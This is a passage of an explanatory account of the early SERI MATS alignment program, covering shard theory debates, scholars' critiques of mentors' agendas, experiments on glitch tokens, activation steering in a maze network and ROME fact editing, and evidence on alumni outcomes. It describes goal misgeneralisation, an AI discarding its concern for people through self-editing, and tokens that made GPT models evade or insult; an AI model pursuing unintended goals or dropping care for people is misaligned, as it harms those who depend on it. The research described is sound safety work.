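Udell's example is a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The taste of sugar triggers a reward built into the brain, which strengthens the computations that had just been active, including one that moves the hand towards a red disc. The next time the baby sees a lollipop, he is more likely to reach for it. If crying has brought a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens the crying too. Over time, many such computations join into a "shard", a part of the mind that becomes active in certain situations and steers behaviour towards what led to rewards in the past. Udell described adults as having many shards and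 making decisions through bargaining between those shards.

This would explain why people avoid some things they would find very rewarding. Heroin strongly activates the brain's reward system, but most people don't want to take it, because their existing shards can predict that a new desire for heroin would displace them. Similarly, someone might turn down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there.

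The theory gives some grounds for hope about alignment. If a trained AI has many values instead of one, developers do not have to get everything exactly right. A shard that values people's welfare could bargain with the others and secure some resources for humanity, even if most of the AI's values were strange. Udell argued that even a small share of the reachable universe's resources would be enormous.

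But a minority shard might not keep its share. Steven Byrnes, whose work had inspired Cameron Berg's distillation in the pilot, pointed out that an AI making itself more consistent could erase some of its desires, as people often want to do with their bad habits. One reader said that if they could edit themselves, they would probably keep a few large ambitions and discard the rest. If an AI discarded its concern for people, a partial success would have achieved nothing.

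Another commenter noticed that the heroin example does not favour shard theory over its rivals. Any agent that wants to keep its present goals will avoid an experience that would replace them, whether it has 50 shards or a single goal. The example counts only against the simple view that people want reward for its own sake. Udell acknowledged such weaknesses and wrote that shard theory would probably not work out. According to the overview, the theory also struggled to explain why people seem to get better with age at learning from old mistakes, often long after any reward or punishment.

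In January 2023 Leon Lang, a scholar in the winter cohort, tried to make shard theory easier to judge by dividing it into ten separate claims and giving a verdict on each. Six of the claims did not need the concept of a shard. Lang agreed with one of these, that the whole training process, and not only the reward, determines how a trained agent behaves. Lang also agreed that alignment researchers should study how people acquire their values, tentatively agreed with two other claims, and was undecided about the remaining six.

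Shard theory's most ambitious claims drew the strongest doubts. Its supporters claimed that training with rewards produces systems that act without grading their possible actions by an internal measure. Lang objected that some existing systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, appear to search for actions to which they assign a high value. The idea of a shard was also too broad to test in AI systems, because almost any computation that training had strengthened would count as one. Lang wrote that "definitions do not constitute theorems", and noted that Turner himself had come to think that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

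Lang's list was more useful than another general argument for or against shard theory because it let researchers accept some of the theory's claims and reject others. Someone could agree, for example, that reward need not become a system's goal but reject the idea of bargaining shards. Two critics had attacked different parts of the theory that autumn. Geoffrey Miller's critique was based on the heritability of human values, which bears on the claim that people learn their values during life. Nate Soares questioned whether the approach could produce an AI that reliably makes diamonds. *Shard Theory*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, includes both critiques. Turner grew tired of arguing on the forum and moved to experiments, including some on networks that solve mazes.

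### Scholars who criticised the mentors' agendas

Lang also co-wrote a critique of natural abstractions, Wentworth's main subject, while Wentworth was a mentor in the program. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the agenda into separate claims and formally proves several results that Wentworth had only sketched. One part of the agenda describes an abstraction as redundant information, recoverable from many different parts of a system. The temperature of a gas is an example, because a thermometer gives roughly the same reading anywhere in the gas.

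They then pointed out that the theorems dealt with infinitely large systems, though every real mind is finite. The definitions also depended on how someone chose to describe a system, for example by the position of each particle or by the centre of mass and the distances from it. And although Wentworth considered the central hypothesis a question for experiments, nobody had run a major test of it. Wentworth agreed with much of this and conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" about one claim. He rejected the complaint that the work was too informal, arguing that formal definitions are a waste of effort until researchers know which ones are right. He later admitted that extending the results to finite systems had been harder than he expected.

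David Matolcsi, a winter scholar, reviewed infra-Bayesianism, the branch of Kosoy's agenda that Thomas Larsen had nearly studied alone. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses. An ordinary Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses about the world is correct and learns which one. But no agent can consider every possible world, and an agent cannot contain a complete description of a world that it is part of. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave some facts about the world open, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

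Matolcsi questioned whether infra-Bayesian theory would help researchers much in understanding real AI. Kosoy guessed that powerful systems would come close enough to the infra-Bayesian ideal for the theory to be informative, but Matolcsi could easily imagine that the first systems able to threaten humanity would not reason very coherently. The review included both Matolcsi's doubts and Kosoy's answers.

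These reviews are good evidence that scholars could learn an agenda thoroughly and still reject parts of it, as Kidd hoped they would. They are weaker evidence that most scholars did so, because a scholar who accepted a mentor's view had no reason to write one. Criticising an agenda also takes less independence than starting one. Hebbar and Treutlein worked on questions close to Hubinger's, and Udell explained a theory that Turner and Pope had begun. Of the scholars discussed here, Lanham probably went furthest with an idea of her own, but she had thought of it before the program started. The program gave her time to develop it and several experienced people to discuss it with.

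Scholars could also stay interested in an agenda after criticizing it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a later survey entry, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time. It lists among recent results a paper Lang co-wrote on how causes at different levels of abstraction fit together.

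## Experiments on neural networks by the early scholars

Scholars who worked with trained networks could often test an idea the day they had it. In four projects from 2022 and early 2023, scholars examined what a network had learned and whether they could change it.

Publication dates are a poor guide to the scholars' cohorts. MATS lists two of the four projects under summer 2022, though both appeared in February 2023. Bilal Chughtai thanks "SERI MATS 2.1" in the acknowledgements of *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). The winter cohort was 3.0, so 2.1 was probably an autumn continuation of the summer program. That would also explain the "Autumn 2022" cohort mentioned in MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. Rumbelow's co-author Matthew Watkins worked in both Berkeley and London, according to Hachette Australia's *Matthew Watkins*, which fits the London extension.

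| Scholars | Subject | Mentor | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques Thibodeau | Editing facts in language models | William Saunders, Alex Gray | Summer 2022 |
| Jessica Rumbelow, Matthew Watkins | Words that disrupt GPT models | Unclear | Summer 2022, probably its autumn continuation |
| Bilal Chughtai | How small networks combine group elements | Neel Nanda | Summer 2022, probably its autumn continuation |
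| Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer | Goals of a maze-solving network | Alex Turner | Winter 2022–23 |

Thibodeau did most of the work in summer 2022 and thanked Saunders and Gray for their mentorship, which is good evidence that Saunders was a mentor that summer.

### Words that broke ChatGPT

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, started from a technique for studying image classifiers. A researcher takes random pixels and uses gradient descent to adjust them until the network assigns the highest possible probability to a label such as "goldfish". If the resulting picture shows only water, the network has learned to recognise the fish's surroundings instead of the fish. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to apply this technique to language models by choosing an output and searching for the prompt most likely to produce it.

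Text is harder to adjust than pixels. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (50,257 for GPT-2 and GPT-3), and there are no intermediate values between two tokens. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which gradient descent can adjust. Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings this way, keeping them close to those of real tokens so that they could convert the result back into a prompt.

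This works only because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. While studying this, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each, expecting a typical member. They kept getting the same few odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which mostly didn't belong to the cluster. Many of these tokens turned out to be among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the smallest embeddings.

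When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each token, and gave the few thousand it couldn't repeat to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. Of these, 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The GPT-3 model responded to some of the other 133 or so with evasions or insults, and to one with "You are a banana." Its answers sometimes changed between attempts, even at a setting that should always give the same answer.

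Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had drawn up the list of tokens from one collection of text and trained the models on another, more carefully chosen one. A string common in the first collection but nearly absent from the second would get its own token, but the model would never learn what to do with it. Commenters on the post traced several strings to users of a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were very common, but their comments were an obvious thing to leave out of training.

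One commenter thought the clustering near the average might be specific to GPT-2, which uses the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. Training constantly lowers the predicted probability of tokens that never occur, and in GPT-2 this also moves their embeddings. But the post's list of central tokens came from GPT-J, an open model that another commenter said has separate tables, so a shared table can't be the whole explanation. Another commenter saw nothing new in the result and called it "hubness", the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be close neighbours of many others. Hubness could explain why the same tokens kept appearing in the clusters, but not why the models couldn't repeat them.

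OpenAI appears to have fixed ChatGPT by 14 February, nine days after the post. The fault came from how developers had prepared the data, and it was not dangerous in itself. The main lesson for testing was that ordinary use would rarely have exposed the problem, because only about one token in 380 was truly strange. The two scholars found it while examining the embeddings for another reason.

### How small networks combine rotations

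Chughtai and colleagues asked whether different networks trained on the same task learn the same solution. If so, researchers can study a small network and apply what they learn to others. Otherwise, they may have to examine every important network separately, which would require much more automation.

The task came from group theory. A group is a set of actions that someone can combine to get another action in the set. The four rotations of a square, by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, form a small group, in which a turn of 90° followed by one of 180° gives 270°. A representation assigns a matrix to each action so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the actions:

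ρ(90°) = [0 −1; 1 0], ρ(180°) = [−1 0; 0 −1]

ρ(90°)ρ(180°) = [0 1; −1 0] = ρ(270°)

(A semicolon separates rows.) To find the answer, the network compares this product with each candidate. It multiplies the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and takes the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal). For the correct candidate, the two rotations cancel out and the trace reaches its maximum, which is 2 here.

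The same group also has a simpler representation, which assigns 1 to turns of 0° and 180° and −1 to the other two. A network can use both and add the scores:

| Candidate answer | Score from the matrices | Score from ±1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 90° | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 270° | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The simpler representation narrows the answer to two candidates, and combining both representations singles out 270°. Nanda's network for addition modulo 113 uses a special case of this algorithm, since it represents numbers as rotations of a circle. The core idea came from Sam Marks after a conversation at a party. MATS's *Sam Marks* places him in the summer 2022 cohort.

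The main experiment used the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, in which the order of the rearrangements matters. The network used two of the group's six nontrivial basic representations: the one-dimensional "sign" representation and a four-dimensional "standard" one. Scores calculated from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the real outputs with the calculated ones, the network's error on new examples fell by 70%, so most of what they had left out was noise. When they removed the standard representation's product from the network's activity, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (ln 120 ≈ 4.8).

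They then examined 56 networks, training two designs on each of seven groups from four random starting points. All 56 used the algorithm. But when the researchers trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Most learned the sign representation early, but they did not learn the other representations in strict order of size. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total weight.

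Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles, and counted against "strong" universality, in which they share the same specific parts. The experiment was unusually favourable to finding shared principles because mathematicians already had a complete list of the possible representations, which nobody has for language. The account of the multiplication was also less complete than the rest. They worked out how the neurons multiply for one-dimensional representations, but about 12% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation remained unexplained, though removing the unexplained part did no harm.

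Chughtai and Rumbelow have both continued in the field, and with many others they co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### A mouse in a maze

Turner's winter team studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network is still competent but pursues something its developers didn't intend. Shard theory led Turner to expect the network to have several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others. The team recorded its predictions before starting.

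The team first looked only at behaviour, in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that always guessing the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a statistical model based on three distances. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This would be unexpected if the network simply maximised reward, because the mouse can't walk through walls.

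The team had predicted the effect, which counts in favour of shard theory. But the network reads the maze as an image, which alone might make nearby cheese more influential, without anything like a shard. In an earlier analysis, in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the team found that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese if the fork was far from the corner, with the other distances held constant. They had predicted the opposite and could not explain the result.

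#### Subtracting the cheese

Next, the researchers edited the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They recorded the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and took the difference:

*v* = *A*(with cheese) − *A*(without cheese)

They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, where they had measured the vector, this gives the activations for a maze with no cheese. Elsewhere the activations are different, and nobody had trained the network to work after such a subtraction. Yet in tests on 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect was not just damage to the network.

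However, *adding* the vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby. Grietzer therefore suggested that subtracting the vector hid the cheese at one location rather than weakening a general attraction to it. This fits both findings, because a stronger signal makes no difference when the network already detects the cheese.

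The team then found a more precise way to control the mouse. The 32,768 activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of 16 by 16 numbers. Grietzer noticed that high values in one of them, channel 55, marked the position of the cheese, and the team found 11 such channels. Turner guessed that moving the high values in channel 55 would also move the mouse. When the team set a single number in that channel to 5.5, the mouse often walked to the corresponding place in the maze. As a check, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels contained only the position of the cheese.

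The researchers had only partial control. They measured it by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct step on the direct route to a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. For a target ten steps away, these values would give the mouse a chance of

0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% or 0.695¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

of walking straight there without a wrong move, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the team had not found.

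One commenter asked why the team called channel 55 part of the network's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. The reply was that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that aren't motivations, and that changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to redirect its pursuit. This is reasonable as a definition, but the commenter's distinction matters for safety. Deceiving a system about where its goal lies is different from giving it a better goal, and the deception may fail once the system has another source of information.

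#### From mazes to language models

In the forum post, the team conjectured that the same arithmetic might change the values of language models. A researcher could subtract a model's activations for unkind replies from those for kind ones and add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. Turner initially gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results.

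By May 2023 Turner's team had steered GPT-2-XL this way. For example, adding the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" made the model's text more positive. Further work applied similar vectors to Llama 2, a larger open model. Turner's group did much to popularise the technique, now called activation steering, but did not invent it. Mini and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from language models.

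In the post, the team also expressed the hope that a simple edit might remove deception from an advanced model, though they thought it probably would not. The maze was an easy case because the researchers could remove the cheese from the image and know that nothing else had changed. To make a deception vector, they would need examples in which they already knew whether the model was being deceptive.

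### Did the Eiffel Tower move?

*But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022) tests ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method other researchers had published in 2022 for changing a single fact in a language model. The best-known edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model may then give directions past the Colosseum when asked how to get to the tower. Thibodeau asked whether such an edit changes the model's knowledge or only its responses to certain words. Thibodeau had hoped that a much better method might one day let developers change what a model searches for.

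ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", that layer receives a list of numbers *k*, the key, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to retrieve information about the tower. As a later version of the post explains, the method first estimates a typical key *k*\* by averaging over 50 versions of the sentence with different text in front. It then uses gradient descent to find an output *v*\* that makes the model name Rome. In simplified form, the new matrix is

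*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ, with *u*ᵀ*k*\* = 1

so *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *k*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k*, a number that is close to zero if *k* has little in common with *k*\*. The edit can therefore leave most other facts alone.

This also explains much of what Thibodeau found, mostly in GPT-2. A prompt about the famous tower in Rome lacks the words that produce the Eiffel Tower's key, and the edited model completed it with "Colosseum". Asked to name the famous tower in Paris, the model still answered with the Eiffel Tower, and once added that the tower was in Rome. Thibodeau also edited the model to make French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue. The model then gave French whenever the prompt contained Bezos's name, but Spanish when the prompt used "the founder of Amazon" instead.

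Another edit changed the model to say that cheese comes from cow dung instead of milk. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar or feta. For "cheese" itself, the log probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making "milk" about 3,400 times less likely (*e*^8.13 ≈ 3,400). So the edit affected some words with similar keys, whether or not the new fact logically applied to them, and was not tied to exact wording, as Thibodeau had begun to suspect.

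Thibodeau's experiments include enough clear failures to show that ROME does not revise a model's whole picture of the world. They are weaker evidence of how often the method fails, because they covered only a few edits and the results depended heavily on the prompt. One commenter also pointed out that the task is underspecified. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it could have been moved there or always have been there. These two possibilities have different implications for Paris, so even with a perfect editing method, the user would have to specify which one to assume.

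ROME was not meant to change a model's whole understanding, and its developers discussed the one-way nature of the edits in an interview after Thibodeau raised it with them. A successor method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits, whereas ROME began to damage a model after about ten. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli) later traced the sudden collapse of edited models to irregularities in ROME's code and corrected them. This made repeated editing more reliable, but a stable edit can still leave the model with contradictory answers about the same tower.

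### Forum posts and papers

The four projects reached readers in different ways. The table shows each project's points and comments on LessWrong and the citation count on MATS's summer 2022 page. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Project | Forum post | Paper | Points | Comments | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts | 30 December 2022 | – | 104 | 2 | – |
| Strange tokens | 5 February 2023 | – | 676 | 205 | 18 |
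| Small networks | – | February 2023 (preprint) | – | – | 144 |
| Maze | 11 March 2023 | October 2023 | 328 | 27 | – |

The forum was the quickest way to reach a wide audience. Rumbelow and Watkins published after about two months' work, and within four days their finding had spread to other readers through the blogger Scott Alexander's newsletter. *ChatGPT goes wild! Is "SolidGoldMagikarp" the new "42"?* (2023) picked it up there, and Vice News also covered it. Papers could also come out quickly. Chughtai and colleagues released theirs as a preprint in the same month, without waiting for the conference.

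Forum readers also provided a kind of review that a conference could hardly have organised. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, a bot whose name was one of the strange tokens, explained what it had done. Other readers found the counting forum, questioned the statistics, and pointed out that researchers had published a similar search for prompts in 2019. But this kind of review depends on attracting readers, whereas a conference assigns reviewers to every paper. Thibodeau's post, which corrected a common misunderstanding of an influential method, got two comments. It probably got its best review beforehand, when Thibodeau shared drafts or discussed the work with several people, including Nanda and Daniel Paleka.

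Popularity on the forum did not bring many citations. The post on strange tokens became one of the highest-rated ever on LessWrong, which puzzled at least one commenter, but the paper on small networks has eight times as many citations. Neither ratings nor citations measure quality well. Readers enjoyed seeing a chatbot insult people, but researchers can more easily build on a paper that gives a complete algorithm and states exactly what the experiments tested. Academics may also be reluctant to cite a forum post. Publishing a paper doesn't entirely solve this, since Turner later complained that other researchers gave too little credit to the maze paper and the work on GPT-2-XL.

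The maze team published both a post and a paper. In the March post, they said they had not yet measured how well they could steer the mouse to different places. The paper combined that post with two others and, according to the team's announcement, added experiments that measured this. Mrinank Sharma, who was not a main contributor to the post, wrote most of the paper, which appeared nearly eight months after the research phase ended. Few scholars could have finished both pieces in the program's eight weeks.

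## Judging whether the program worked

The effect of SERI MATS is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program (the counterfactual). Counting the research its scholars produced, the careers they went on to have and the organisations they founded doesn't measure this difference, because some scholars would have done the same things anyway.

That difference can change the verdict completely. Open Philanthropy gave about $3.6 million for the 58 winter scholars in November 2022. Suppose that 78% of them went on to work on alignment, a figure borrowed from a later survey. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 50% would have done so anyway, and that in half of the remaining cases someone equally good would have filled the same job. The program then added

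58 × (0.78 − 0.50) × 0.5 ≈ 8

researchers to the field, at about $440,000 each. Dividing the money by all 45 scholars who found alignment work would give only about $79,000. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the 78%, and very little concerns the other two numbers.

### What alumni reported in 2024

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, from the pilot to summer 2023, and published the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* in September 2024. MATS asked alumni what they were working on, whether they had found jobs or published research, and how much the program had contributed. It also asked about connections, career plans and any harm the program had done. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) responded.

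| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% |
| Got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS | 54% |
| Published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% |
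| MATS sped up publication by more than six months | 10% |
| MATS sped up publication by one to six months | 14% |
| Met a research collaborator through MATS | 63% |

("Control" means ways of using an AI safely even if it is misaligned, and "capabilities" means work that makes AI more powerful.)

MATS adds the first two rows and reports that 78% of respondents work on alignment. The 49% employed to do so is a firmer measure of careers changed, because an employer had decided their work was worth paying for. "Independently" can describe a well-funded researcher or someone living on savings between applications. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

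The figure for publications that might not have happened without MATS is also 78%, by coincidence. It is imprecise because MATS reports "possibly" and "probably" answers together, and a person who thinks there was a 10% chance of never publishing can honestly answer "possibly".

Among respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Scholars generally got less value from mentors who had very little time for them. Some respondents described harm. One came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community, another had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while, and a machine learning engineer thought they would have learned more engineering in their old job.

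#### What the missing answers allow

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. If a share *s* of the respondents work in alignment, the true share among all alumni must lie between

0.46*s* and 0.46*s* + 0.54

The lower limit applies if nobody who didn't answer the survey works in alignment, and the upper limit applies if they all do. The limits are 36% and 90% for *s* = 0.78, and 23% and 77% for the stricter figure of 49%.

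Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If those who didn't answer were half as likely as the respondents to work in alignment, the true share would be

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0.39 ≈ 57%

It is reasonable to believe that more than half of the early alumni were still in the field in 2024, though the survey can't prove it.

The survey is even weaker evidence about the first three cohorts, because MATS did not split the answers by cohort. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars, and only about 56 respondents said they worked in alignment, so all of them could have come from that one cohort. This is very unlikely, but because it is possible, the survey gives no minimum for how many scholars from the first three cohorts worked in alignment.

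### Newer figures

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It later published a breakdown by cohort that starts with summer 2023 and covers 106 of these respondents, so at most 17 had finished their last program in one of the first three cohorts. The analysis recommends treating the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

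It also concludes that connections and credentials helped alumni more than new skills did. The answers only partly support this. Increased skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Connections and credentials received more mentions than skill only if the last three answers are added together.

In a recruiting notice for summer 2026, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. Later in 2026, MATS reported on its website that 75% of alumni worked in alignment, transparency and security, and that participants had produced more than 220 research papers with over 19,000 citations. The lower percentage includes alumni who had only just finished, so it doesn't necessarily mean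 that people are leaving the field. MATS does not say in either place how many alumni it traced.

The best outside check is Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which draws on 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Preliminary results suggested that about 80% of the fellows were still working in AI safety. Clay described this as a rough indication, produced quickly with AI tools and personal judgement. The profiles came from people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved to another industry may not list it. Clay's figure and MATS's own are therefore probably both too high, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

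### Four early alumni

Individual careers show more clearly how the program might have made a difference. Each organisation existed by the date given below, but may have been founded earlier. A dash means the person has given no public estimate.

| Scholar | Cohort and mentor | Afterwards | Own estimate of the program's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23, Evan Hubinger | Apollo Research, by May 2023 | Apollo almost certainly would not exist |
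| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 and extension, Evan Hubinger | Timaeus, by September 2024 | Research agenda came more than a year sooner |
| Thomas Larsen | Summer 2022, John Wentworth; winter 2022–23, Nate Soares | MIRI, then the Center for AI Policy, then the AI Futures Project by 2026 | Learned more than three times as fast |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Autumn 2022, mentor unclear | Leap Labs, by May 2023 | – |

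Hobbhahn gives the most specific explanation, which is that founders need to know and trust one another, and MATS let them watch other people work for two months without commitment. Apollo Research, an alignment organisation in London, already existed about three months after the research phase ended, which fits this account. Still, Hobbhahn was doing alignment research before joining and might have founded something similar with other people. The alumni survey includes a nearly identical statement about Apollo, but that statement is also Hobbhahn's, so it is not independent evidence.

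While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, then helped organise two conferences on the subject and now runs Timaeus, which studies it. According to Timaeus's entry in the survey, which is more cautious than Hobbhahn's, something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but later. This is more useful than a yes or no because it gives the size of the effect.

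Larsen continued working at MIRI after the program, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and later joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. This career path is a success for the program if any work on AI risk counts, but a loss if only technical research does. Rumbelow published the finding about strange tokens in February 2023, and by May, Kidd was listing Leap Labs, Rumbelow's interpretability company, among the organisations that alumni had started.

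These four are among the most successful of about 94 people, so their success is weak evidence of how the others did. Much of what is known about them also comes from testimonials that MATS chose to publish. Jay Bailey's shows how much this selection can matter. It calls the program "an excellent environment to get productive work done", but in a later essay Bailey recalled not getting much done that winter. Both statements may be sincere. Even without a productive winter, Bailey met a collaborator in Berkeley, got funding for a joint project and later worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

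Outside praise can also involve conflicts of interest. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution introduced MATS as "by many accounts the most impactful" source of AI safety researchers, but had personally donated to the program, and MATS sponsors the podcast.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but found it troubling that 30% of respondents to its 2024 survey would have come without any stipend. People that determined might well have become alignment researchers by another route, in which case the survey mostly measures how well MATS chooses people.

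This objection applies especially to the early cohorts, because the pilot's nominations and the long, unpaid applications of 2022 had already selected for promising and determined people, who might have succeeded in another program or without one.

Helping a scholar get a job they would never have found alone may not add anyone to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate, the program has only changed who got the job. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on this question, probably because answering it requires asking employers instead of alumni.

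Kidd has answered that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and that the realistic alternative for a junior researcher is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers an email. This is a good reply for 2022, when few researchers were offering to mentor anyone and being willing to work unpaid was not enough to get a mentor. Speed is also valuable, since bringing forward the careers of all 58 winter scholars by six months would have given the field 29 more years of work.

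There is little evidence of how much time scholars gained. In the 2024 survey, 24% said that MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month, though people who thought they would never have published otherwise may not have chosen that answer. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of scholars might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% might have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could choose more than one answer. Some were evidently already on their way into the field, while others might have gone elsewhere.

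#### A study that nobody has run

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed a place. Small differences in application scores near the cutoff are weak evidence of differences in ability, so the two groups should be nearly alike except that one took part. The researcher would check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of that information is public, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey.

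Kidd objected mainly to another suggestion, that MATS admit some applicants at random, because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own scholars and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Neither objection applies to a study of past applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the program's main funder, had investigated the program's impact in detail several times but never published the results. A funder needs to know whether a grant was a good use of its money, which is related to whether the program worked but is a different question.

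One commenter, who had worked on a similar program, made the better objection that a few outstanding participants may account for most of a program's value, and a comparison at the cutoff wouldn't measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, so the study would show whether MATS should have admitted a few more people, but not whether the program was worth running.

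The first open cohort would also be too small to study alone. Suppose 70% of the 31 summer scholars were in the field 18 months later, compared with 45% of 31 people who narrowly missed a place. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 31 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 31) ≈ 0.12

The real effect could then be anywhere from about 1 to 49 percentage points. If the winter cohort showed the same pattern, adding its 58 scholars and as many near misses would narrow the range to between 11 and 39 points. The range would still be wide, but the comparison would be better evidence than all the testimonials together. It would require only the old applications, if the organisers kept them, and the applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using them.

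### Recruits for AI companies

A program that teaches people to do research on neural networks also makes them more employable at the companies building the most powerful ones. Some alumni may then use the skills and contacts they gained with a charity's money to help those companies develop dangerous systems faster.

The survey's 1.4% is weak evidence against this worry, because it represents one person and alumni who had left safety work for capabilities might have preferred not to reply. MATS originally published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people counted had not completed any of the first four programs and two others had answered too late. Including the late answers, three people from the first four programs were working in capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though one of them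 described the job as alignment and pretraining. The third worked on startups meant to improve safety. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally counted themselves under alignment.

Kidd addressed the problem in May 2023 in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so most would probably have worked in AI anyway. The organisers advertised mainly to people already worried about AI risk, paid less than an industry internship, and asked applicants questions that someone interested only in a career would find tedious. Kidd also estimated that an additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because most of the latter "do pointless stuff like image generation".

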